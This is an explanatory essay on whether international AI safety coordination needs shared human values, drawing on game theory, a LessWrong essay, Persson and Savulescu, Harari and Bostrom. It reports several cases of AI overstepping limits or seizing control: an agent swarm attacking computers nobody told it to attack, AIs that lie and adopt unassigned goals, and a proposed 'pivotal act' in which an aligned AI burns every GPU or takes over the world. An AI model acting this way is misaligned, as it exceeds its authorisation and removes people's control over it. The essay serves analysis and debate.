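# Does global coordination on AI safety require all humans to share the same values?

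## What would have to be coordinated, and what sharing values means

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Much of this work is technical and happens inside companies, but a growing part concerns what companies and governments would have to do together. Parties coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another to reach an outcome none of them could secure alone. Some writers hold that humanity will survive advanced AI only if people everywhere come to share a goal and accept sacrifices for it. Others reply that agreement on values is unattainable and that coordination doesn't require it. Both sides use phrases like "human alignment" loosely, and much of the dispute is about what the words mean.

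The case for international coordination starts with how far the harm from AI could spread. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. No single government could keep such a botnet out. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 concluded more generally that AI safety is a global public good, as Nathan Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to supply it, so parties tend to leave supplying it to others.

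Competition is another obstacle, because a developer that slows down to test its systems may lose ground to those that do not. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that says every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Philippe Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them. Between states, the fear is about power as well as profit. Amodei wants a slower pace, but not one that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. It is uncertain how much ground a cautious party would lose, but the fear of losing it can be enough to keep everyone from slowing down.

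### From incident warnings to a ban

Proposed arrangements require very different amounts of restraint. Exchanging warnings about incidents probably requires the least. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to strengthen early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. The governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A party that shares warnings gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassment, but it can keep building whatever it likes, and it may want to receive such warnings even from an enemy.

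Common tests require more coordination, because outsiders examine the systems and the parties must agree on what counts as dangerous. The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. The Venice scientists proposed a more elaborate scheme, in which developers would show their own national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines. Models above an early-warning threshold would need much more rigorous assurance than the limited testing required below it. States would recognise one another's procedures without having to adopt a single law.

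Parties start giving up things they want when they agree to limit the pace of development. Fauchet describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on common capability limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Amodei proposes slowing down in steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, then companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones as far as they can. Such a limit needs verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees little hope of a binding treaty on pace for now and proposes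 an international standards body instead.

The most demanding proposal is a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. (US officials have applied the word to all AI since September 2026.) *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, argues for a ban on the grounds that no technical method in sight would let people stay in control of such systems. If that is right, a single defector could ruin the ban for everyone. A limit on the pace of development is less fragile, since it may still provide extra time when a minor developer breaks it.

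Governments have so far signed AI agreements most readily when signing commits them to little. In February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States, backed the Delhi Declaration on AI, and Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) traces the breakthrough to a clause that made its guidelines voluntary and non-binding. But weak commitments don't fully explain who signs. The Paris Call is also mild, and the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting that produced it, yet neither the United States nor China had signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

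### Four things that pass for human alignment

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. When writers carry the word "alignment" over to people, they may have any of four conditions in mind:

- Value alignment among humans: people hold the same ultimate values, ranked in the same way.
- A shared goal: there is one outcome that people all want, whatever else they value and for whatever reasons.
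- Compatible interests: each party can get what it wants, or enough of it, without the others having to lose.
- Compliance: each party acts as an agreement requires, whatever its values or motives.

Suppose two rival states, one religious and one secular, both stop training AI models at the same limit, such as a fixed amount of computation. The leaders of the religious state stop because they believe that God forbids people to make a mind greater than their own. The leaders of the secular state, who do not share that belief, stop because their engineers do not know how to control models trained beyond the limit.

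Both states comply, and an inspector who counted their chips could not tell them apart. Their ultimate values differ, which could matter later. If the engineers learn to control stronger systems, the secular state will want to lift the limit and the religious state will not. For now, their interests on this issue are compatible, even if they still quarrel over a border.

It is harder to say whether the two states share a goal. They do if both want nobody to train past the limit. But the religious leaders may believe only that they have a duty not to do so themselves, and not care what unbelievers build. In that case the two states act alike without sharing a goal, because there is no outcome that both are trying to bring about.

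Small changes to the story show more ways that one condition can hold without another. If the religious state were eager to go past the limit, and held back only because the secular state sells it chips and would cut off the supply if it did, it would still comply, though the two states would want opposite things. If instead both states belonged to the same faith and each was convinced that it ought to lead the faithful, they would agree on nearly every moral question and could still fight over which of them gets the strongest AI. People would ordinarily say that these two states share their values, but in the strict sense they do not, because they rank the outcomes differently, each putting its own leadership first.

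The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) made a similar distinction for AI in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*. Barnett started from a definition by fellow researcher Paul Christiano, which says an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The AI might do this because it shares the operator's values, or as a trade, the way an employee works for a wage. In Barnett's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips takes a job, does it properly and spends its pay on paperclips. The employer gets the work done without having to care about paperclips.

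People routinely trade without sharing values. A shopkeeper and a customer need to agree only on the price. The worry is that such a partner keeps the bargain only while it benefits from it, and a party that becomes much stronger than the rest may no longer benefit. This worry is most serious for deals between humans and a superintelligence, but it also applies to two states if advanced AI would make one of them much stronger.

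### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether rivals can hold to a limit depends partly on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists use two simple models for this. In both, two states, A and B, choose at the same time between holding back and racing, and neither can bind itself in advance. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

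The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these numbers in *Against racing to AGI* to set out a view they reject, that nations should race to build AI as capable as the best humans. In their own account, the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

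A prisoner's dilemma can arise even when nobody is selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not. A state that wants to use AI to spread its faith and one that wants to use it to cure disease could face this dilemma.

The assurance game changes the ranking. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a story that goes back to Rousseau, which is why people also call it a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Put into terms of racing and holding back, its payoffs are these:

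| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If A is sure that B will hold back, holding back is better, by 4 to 3, and if A is sure that B will race, racing is better, by 3 to 0. Each party prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. But with these numbers, A should hold back only if the probability that B will too is above 75 percent, because holding back is worth on average 4 times that probability, while racing is worth 3 whatever B does. At even odds, for example, holding back is worth 2 and racing 3.

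In an assurance game, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough for them to cooperate, because each side wants to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence does not help by itself, because a state that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing. The parties have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, or deal with each other repeatedly so that cheating leads to losses later.

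In both tables, going from a race to joint restraint is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a state that is already racing alone would drop from 4 to 3 if it agreed to joint restraint. A state that expects to race alone therefore has no reason to sign unless somebody compensates it.

A real race may fit neither table. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn more per round than two who both play safe, and only the accumulated risk of losing everything can turn the race into a dilemma. The size of the danger therefore strongly affects which game the parties are playing, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows for two rival firms.

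### What "requires" could mean

The claim that coordination requires shared values may mean that nobody can coordinate without them. One counterexample would refute this, and the religious and secular states would be one if they existed. Real cases also count against the claim, but they required less of the participants. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* for quite different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one. Signing a request, however, requires little of the signer. The United States and China remained rivals after agreeing in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times'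 *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes, but neither had to give up a weapon.

The claim may also include the idea that shared values are sufficient for coordination. The stag hunt is a counterexample, because both hunters prefer the stag but can still end up with hares. Complete agreement would remove one of the two traps, the prisoner's dilemma, because parties who ranked all outcomes identically would have the same favourite outcome. They could still both race if each expected the other to.

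The weakest reading of "requires" is that shared values help coordination, which hardly anyone would deny. People who trust one another's aims probably need fewer inspections, and they have less to renegotiate when circumstances change. But on this reading, shared values have to be weighed against other things that help, such as better verification, and it matters which of them people can bring about in time.

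The answer may also depend on what the parties are coordinating. The claim that shared values are necessary is least plausible for incident warnings, which even enemies can exchange when both benefit, and most plausible for a permanent ban on superintelligence. This is because a partner that stopped only because it lacked a safe method will start again when it believes it has found one.

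## The argument that survival requires shared goals and sacrifice

Writers who think that humanity must unite to survive AI seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Its parts turn up in philosophy papers, speeches and forum posts, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. Several parties can build an AI able to kill billions of people, and one of them is enough to do it.
2. Solving AI alignment does not stop a party that ignores the solution.
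3. So every party capable of building such an AI must refrain.
4. Refraining is costly.
5. People reliably bear costs like these only for a goal they share.

Therefore, humanity will survive only if everyone shares that goal and is willing to make sacrifices for it.

This conclusion requires a shared goal, not value alignment among humans, but it covers more people than the premises do. Only parties able to build the AI have to refrain from building it, and most of the world's eight billion people cannot build it. Applying the conclusion to everyone requires another premise, either that the technology will become so cheap that almost anybody could misuse it or that governments will restrain the builders only if their publics want them to.

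### An essay that counts force as alignment

The first three premises appear almost word for word in *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI safety. The essay was online by 11 January 2025, when a comment on AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* linked to it. Its author, a native of the former Soviet Union, thinks AI safety researchers have their priorities wrong, because AI alignment is at best a secondary goal, while human alignment is "both necessary and sufficient" for safety.

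The author borrows a minimal standard for AI alignment from Yudkowsky, under which an AI counts as aligned if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people each time it carries out some pivotal feat of superhuman engineering. Humanity counts as aligned if it won't build, let alone switch on, an AI powerful enough to exceed that risk unless the AI can do something worth the risk and somebody can prove beforehand that it is aligned.

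The argument then has two steps. Even if researchers solved AI alignment today, laboratories that don't care about it could still build an unaligned superintelligence, so the solution would not be enough. If nobody solved alignment but humanity refused to switch on any superintelligence without a proof of it, an unaligned one would never run, though humanity might have to wait forever for a safe one.

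Yudkowsky's answer to careless laboratories is a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence does something drastic to stop all the others, such as burning every GPU (the chips on which AI runs). The author classifies this as human alignment achieved by force instead of persuasion, but does not object to it. When a commenter suggested that an aligned AI might instead design a system of voluntary contracts to replace centralized government, the author replied that somebody else would build an unaligned superintelligence in about six months, so the aligned AI would have to take over the world and impose the better system before then.

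So human alignment in this essay depends only on what people build. Rulers who detest one another would count as aligned, and so would engineers whose chips an AI had just burned, as long as none of them switched on the dangerous AI. Of the four things called human alignment, this is closest to compliance, though it's arguably weaker, because an engineer without chips isn't complying with anything. It also makes the claim that human alignment is necessary true almost by definition, since anything that keeps people from building the dangerous AI counts as alignment, whether it's a treaty or a bombing campaign. The essay defends premises 1 to 3 well but doesn't support premise 5, and by allowing that force could stop people from building the AI, it counts against the idea that they have to share a goal.

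"Sufficient" is also weaker than it sounds, because the author's threshold applies to each task separately. If humanity ran three tasks, each with an independent 49 percent risk, the chance of avoiding a billion deaths would be 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent. For AIs that run all the time, the author allows a combined risk of 1 percent a year, a number the author calls completely arbitrary. That leaves about a 37 percent chance of avoiding the disaster over a century. A stricter threshold would lower these risks, but humanity would then need much better AI alignment before it could use these systems at all. So human alignment can replace AI alignment only if people are willing to go without superintelligence, perhaps permanently.

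The author is not enthusiastic about force. The essay is illustrated with the cover of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), on which many small figures make up one giant ruler, and the author reads the book as a plea that even absolute power is better than civil war. But the essay also uses the Soviet Union as a warning. In its account, the Party showed children a tapestry of humanity's glorious future, and when they grew up it ordered them into a meat grinder behind the tapestry, without explaining how that would help. A similar campaign for AI safety might make people hate the cause as many Eastern Europeans hate communism, and then humanity would probably die of AI anyway. The author thinks that aligning all of humanity as fast as necessary could easily be worse than extinction, so the essay is an odd text to cite for the view that survival depends on sacrifice.

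### Where the premises are weak

The claim that AI could kill billions is less secure than many researchers once thought, at least for AI that developers build with some care. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in January cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit an AI safety job because current methods looked good enough. But a 5 percent chance of extinction is still enormous, and both researchers seem to assume that developers will use existing methods. The LessWrong essay assumes a developer who doesn't care about alignment at all, and someone could accept the optimists' numbers and still worry about that developer.

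The other half of premise 1 is that one builder is enough. A general reason to believe this is that harming people is easier than benefiting them, as the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country. Somebody who released a modified virus in the major airports could probably kill as many people much faster. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card.

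The bioethicist John Harris replied that a permanent protection such as a vaccine may save at least as many people as the disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu answered that an attacker could then switch to another weapon, such as Ebola. But they mostly compare one person who wants to kill with one who wants to save, and don't settle whether thousands of well-equipped defenders, with AI of their own, could stop one attacker with a weaker system. Premise 1 is most plausible if the attacker's AI is about as strong as anyone else's, or if it finds a weapon that no defence can stop in time.

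Premise 2 is true, but it's not obvious why anyone would ignore a solution to AI alignment. A company that wants to sell an AI, or a general who wants to command one, wants it to do as it's told. If a reliable method were cheap, most careless developers would probably adopt it out of self-interest. The premise matters when the method is slow or expensive enough to make a developer fall behind its competitors. It also matters when the developer wants to cause harm, because an AI that does what its designers intend would carry out a massacre if they intended one.

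It follows that somebody must keep every capable party from building the dangerous AI. This differs slightly from premise 3, because a party can hold itself back or others can hold it back, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. A party that can't get chips also stops being capable, so the number of parties that must exercise restraint can change.

Refraining clearly has downsides. Patients might wait longer for treatments, companies would lose revenue, and whoever is ahead would give up part of a lead. But some of these downsides depend on what others do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2025) reports in *AI and the Paradox of Trust* that he asked leading AI developers why they were moving so fast. Almost all said they would prefer to go carefully but could not slow down while their competitors did not. If they meant it, they are in an assurance game, in which restraint is a sacrifice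 only for a developer that stops alone. However, a developer that wanted to race regardless of what its rivals did would also have good reason to give this answer.

That leaves premise 5, which the argument depends on most and which is false as stated. People often make large sacrifices for goals they don't share. They pay taxes towards wars they oppose because the state will punish them otherwise, and they do dull and dangerous jobs for employers whose aims they don't care about. Persson and Savulescu point out that pilots, doctors and chefs are often responsible for hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that position. These measures don't require them to share the goals of the people they serve.

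A defender of the premise might argue that somebody has to set up the institution that uses punishments and wages to make unwilling people contribute. Setting it up also takes some sacrifice, and nobody would do it if nobody cared about the goal. This is a much better argument, and it's roughly the one Persson and Savulescu make.

### Persson and Savulescu on moral psychology

Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) is more about climate change, global poverty and weapons of mass destruction than AI, though the 2011 paper lists AI among the technologies that may let perhaps millions of people destroy life on Earth this century. For most of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools had only local, short-lived effects. Natural selection favoured moral dispositions that helped these groups compete with others, and people still have those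 dispositions now that they have the power to wreck the planet.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, list the hard-wired moral tendencies that they think cause trouble. People care most about kin and friends. Seeing one person suffer can move them as much as seeing many suffer, and statistics about distant victims hardly move them at all. They care more about the near future than the remote future, and feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. They also feel entitled to keep what they own even when others need it more. People with these tendencies can still believe, in the abstract, that all human beings matter equally, but the tendencies make them slow to act on that belief. For example, only a few rich democracies have reached the United Nations' goal of giving 0.7 percent of GDP to reduce global inequality.

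This evolutionary story may matter less than it seems to. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) points out that the practical question is whether people can change a disposition, and its origin doesn't settle that. People's tendency to give little to distant strangers would be just as troubling if they had learned it from their parents.

Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. It would use biomedical means, such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic modification, alongside ordinary education and better institutions. In another paper, they add that a morality fit for a global society with powerful technology would be much more demanding than common-sense morality, so people would need stronger motives to live up to it.

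Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen people's motivation to do what they already think is just and beneficial. They believe that people largely agree about what that is, and they leave the remaining disagreements to rational reflection. So their view does not require all humans to share the same values. They assume a rough shared goal and seek to make people more willing to sacrifice for it. That is a large assumption for AI. A leader who sincerely believes that justice requires the nation to get superintelligence first might race harder after the treatment. More altruism could soften such a conviction, but Persson and Savulescu concede that altruism is bound up with partiality, and that boosting it without moral education can lead to worse decisions.

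Harris objected, among other things, that biomedical treatment is unnecessary. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because people who reason better will see what is right, as they have come to see that racism is baseless. Persson and Savulescu replied that people often fail to do what they know is right, as Harris admits, and that cleverer people can be just as weak-willed. They also suspect that opposition to racism is sometimes a façade that collapses when resources run short, and they cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

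Harris also worried about freedom, since people whom a treatment had made incapable of wrongdoing would not be choosing the good. The reply is that enhancement leaves people free on either of two views of freedom. If freedom is compatible with causes fully determining what people decide, then enhancement merely changes the causes, and the enhanced person is as free as anyone who is virtuous by nature. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines the decision, then enhancement cannot determine it either, and the person stays free to do wrong. But on the second view enhancement cannot reliably prevent wrongdoing, which is a problem if a single lapse could be fatal.

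Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a thought experiment they call the God Machine in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, part of a later exchange with Harris. The machine is a computer that monitors everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to decide on murder, torture or some other atrocity, by causing an unexplained change of heart. They don't count this as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve people's motives, but they think that preventing the atrocities would justify the loss of freedom. A God Machine that also blocked decisions to build dangerous AI would protect humanity without anyone sharing a goal or willingly giving anything up. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build one, but their defence of it implies that they, too, see better motives as a way to prevent disaster, which another method could replace if it worked.

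Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think that institutions are the better means. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator. If the disease, scarcity and violence that trigger this hostility are removed, they argue, people's moral concern will widen without any change to their biology. They add that institutions can get people to act as if foreigners mattered equally, even if people cannot feel that way. Persson and Savulescu reply that favouritism flourishes in palaces and in the richest societies, because power and status are always scarce. They don't deny that the threat of punishment affects behaviour more than any drug so far. But in a democracy, they say, voters first have to elect politicians who will impose the sacrifices, and most voters won't do that for the global poor and future generations unless their attitudes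 change.

This reply is strong where one group makes the sacrifice and another benefits. But an AI catastrophe that killed billions would also kill many of the voters, perhaps quite soon. The narrow concerns that Persson and Savulescu worry about, for one's own children and for the next few years, could then favour restraint. Voters would have to believe in the danger, which is hard while the victims are only statistics. But a government needs the support of a majority at most, whether that majority acts from altruism or from fear.

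Persson and Savulescu's appeal to voters also faces an objection from Andersson (2014), a philosophy student. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* argues that the moral defects that are supposed to make enhancement necessary would also keep it from working, because voters too selfish to pay for foreign aid would have to fund the research and then accept the treatment. Persson and Savulescu themselves admitted in 2011 that the techniques might well arrive too late. In 2017 they did not expect adequate funding and were not confident that a safe and effective method would be found. They reply that the danger is bad enough to justify trying everything, and that institutional reforms are not likely to reach all seven billion people either.

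They also claim that even a tiny immoral minority could cause a catastrophe, so reaching everybody matters. Enhancement that worked on 99 percent of eight billion people would leave out 80 million, and those who refused it might well include some of what Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Harris took the programme to be compulsory for all, and it's hard to see how a voluntary one could deal with the threat from such people. Enhancement looks more useful against apathy. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) notes that some threats in the debate come from deliberately destructive inventions, such as biological weapons, and others from people's failure to change their habits, as with antibiotic resistance. Developers who neglect safety under commercial pressure are closer to the second kind,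 and a somewhat stronger conscience might change how they act.

### Harari on trust

Harari argues that people should build more trust among themselves before they build superintelligence. When he asked AI developers why they were in such a hurry, they said they could not trust their human rivals. He then asked whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they were building, and they said they could. Harari calls this the paradox of trust. Humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI, and even primitive AIs can lie and adopt goals that nobody gave them. If humans fight one another, he told the Beijing audience, AI will control them.

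The developers' position may not be paradoxical. A company can, at least for now, test, retrain and switch off its own AI, which it can't do to a competitor. It may also distrust both but think the competitor is more dangerous. Whether that judgement is reasonable depends on how well AI alignment works, which is what Harari doubts. So the comparison with human rivals doesn't add much to the ordinary worry that developers are overconfident about their systems.

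Trust in Harari's sense doesn't require shared values. His examples are strangers who grow one another's food and invent one another's medicines. In *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (Keio University X Dignity Center, 2025), he calls money perhaps the most successful of the shared stories that let strangers cooperate on a large scale. People who trade with money need compatible interests and must expect others to honour it. In terms of the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, Harari wants each side to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will comply by holding back.

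There may not be enough time to rebuild trust. By Harari's account, trust between strangers took thousands of years to develop, whereas developers in the United States and China were saying that human-level AI might be five years away or only one. Harari also said at Keio that trust was collapsing around the world and that the chance of a global agreement on AI risks had disappeared since the last US election, but insisted that it was not too late. Asked how to rebuild trust, Harari called for research drawing on fields from biology to economics, and suggested studying how chimpanzees do it. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, which Hindustan Times also ran as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, Harari expected that the pressure on people to trust AI more would keep growing. If general trust can't recover in time, developers would need a narrower basis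 for believing that their rivals had slowed down, and Harari says little about what it could be.

### AI as the child of a divided society

Supporters of another version of the argument, who write mostly on forums, claim that AI alignment itself will fail until people improve. They compare humanity to a parent who tells a child to be honest and then cheats in front of the child. AI systems learn from records of what people do as well as from what people say they value. If those records show that deceit and ruthless competition bring wealth and power, the systems may learn to deceive and compete ruthlessly. This would make human alignment a precondition for a technical solution, which is a stronger claim than premise 2.

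The parents in this story don't have to share the same ultimate values. Their fault is hypocrisy, which they could correct by acting on the norms of honesty and fairness they already profess. That would still be a kind of compliance, but with morality rather than a treaty. The analogy exaggerates society's part in raising an AI, however. A developer chooses much of what its AI learns from and which behaviour to reward in training, and the human record includes condemnations of fraud as well as examples of it. An AI can know how to cheat without being disposed to cheat, as a detective can. If training can produce that combination, a careful developer could build an honest AI in a dishonest world. If it can't, moral reform would help only after changing an enormous body of existing text and conduct, and it's doubtful that any reform could do that in time.

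AIs could also inherit conflicts from the governments they serve, which is harder to avoid. Suppose that AI alignment works perfectly and two hostile states each build an AI that does exactly what its government wants. Each AI would then pursue its government's side of the conflict, faster and more skilfully than any general could. Better training would not help, because the AIs would already be doing what they were supposed to do. The states would need compatible interests or an agreement that both of them kept, but they would not need the same values.

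### A value consensus in a governance report

According to some official documents, humanity already has a shared goal. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the fundamental value consensus for governing AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries. They accept that states have different institutions and interests, but hold that technology must ultimately serve the public interest and that all parties widely recognize this shared goal.

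They give three reasons for thinking the consensus is real. The first, and the only one about values, is that most governments base their legitimacy on protecting human dignity, social well-being and safety. The second is that AI risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone, so cooperation is the most rational choice. This argument appeals to interests, so it would apply even to a government that cared nothing for foreigners. The third is that international bodies have already produced texts to build on, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

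A goal as broad as "AI for good" is easy to share because it rules out little. The contributors criticize countries that use export controls and technological blockades to gain strategic advantage. A government that restricts chip exports could reply that keeping powerful AI away from a dangerous rival is good for people. Both sides could endorse "AI for good" without changing what they do, so they would share the goal only in a very weak sense.

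The World Internet Conference contributors propose enforcement measures rather than relying on the slogan to change behaviour. They complain that international rules lack enforcement and that countries face few consequences for breaking them. They call for regular compliance reviews, monitoring of risks during development, binding arbitration of disputes, and assessments that would damage the reputation of countries that break their commitments or walk away. Richer and more technically advanced countries would have heavier duties. For emergencies, they want protocols that would let several states quickly suspend risky experiments or halt the deployment of a model. These measures require compliance, which a government might offer out of concern for human dignity or only because it feared an accident in a rival's laboratory.

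## How many people would have to agree

Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to reach everybody. Whether it must reach everybody depends on what the technology can do and who has access to it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how the number of people who would have to agree varies with the technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states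 have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody chose the physics that makes nuclear bombs hard to build.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
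- Limited global governance: the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely for money, power or comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it's true.

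The world could escape by changing any of the three features or by not developing the technology. Bostrom thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technologies sooner. Changing people's motives, which he calls preference modification, is the option closest to the argument for shared goals. He thinks it helps a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

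### When a few individuals can do it

The bomb made of glass and metal is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. Almost everyone may already agree that nobody should destroy a city, but the danger comes from the people who don't. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

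Suppose a moral education campaign wins over half of the 8,000 potential attackers. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, the remaining 4,000 are still far too many. Even if it takes one attacker in each of several hundred cities, 4,000 could probably manage it. Halving their number prevents a catastrophe only if causing one takes between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers.

Nobody knows that number in advance. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a weapon with which one person can kill a million people is about as likely as one with which one person can kill ten million, and so on. On such a scale, 8,000 lies 3.9 tenfold steps above one, and 4,000 lies 3.6 steps above it. If the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to a million, which is six steps, then 8,000 attackers are enough with a probability of 3.9/6, or 65 percent,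 and 4,000 with a probability of 3.6/6, or 60 percent. Here are the results for three ranges:

| Attackers needed | Risk with 8,000 | Risk with 4,000 | Risk with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 48% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 78% | 72% | 38% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 65% | 60% | 32% |

Halving the residual lowers the risk by between 5 and 7.5 percentage points. This is about 8 percent of the original risk in every row, which fits Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 percent. The last column shows that a programme that reformed 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers, far more than any known method could, would still leave about half the risk.

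These figures assume that everyone in the residual can carry out an attack. If attacks are hard, the size of the group matters more. Suppose one successful attack would be enough to cause disaster, and each of the 8,000 has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk is then about 7.7 percent, and halving the group cuts it to 3.9 percent. If each person's chance is one in 1,000, disaster is nearly certain with 8,000 people and still 98 percent likely with 4,000. So reforming or excluding dangerous people helps much more while a technology is still difficult to use. Bostrom similarly notes that if only specialists in a particular type of laboratory could use a new biological discovery for the first few years, closer screening of job applicants could allow time for other defences.

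### When ordinary motives are enough

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which whichever side launched its nuclear missiles first would survive almost unharmed. An ordinary leader with no hatred of humanity would then have a reason to strike first if they feared the other side was about to. By comparison, if each of ten nuclear states had a one in a million chance of wanting to destroy the world, the combined risk from malice would be only about one in 100,000.

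In the first-strike scenario, a change of attitude could help a great deal, because perhaps only two governments would have to change. Bostrom says the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be hard to bring about, but easier than reforming almost the entire apocalyptic residual. It would also require only friendlier relations, not value alignment among humans.

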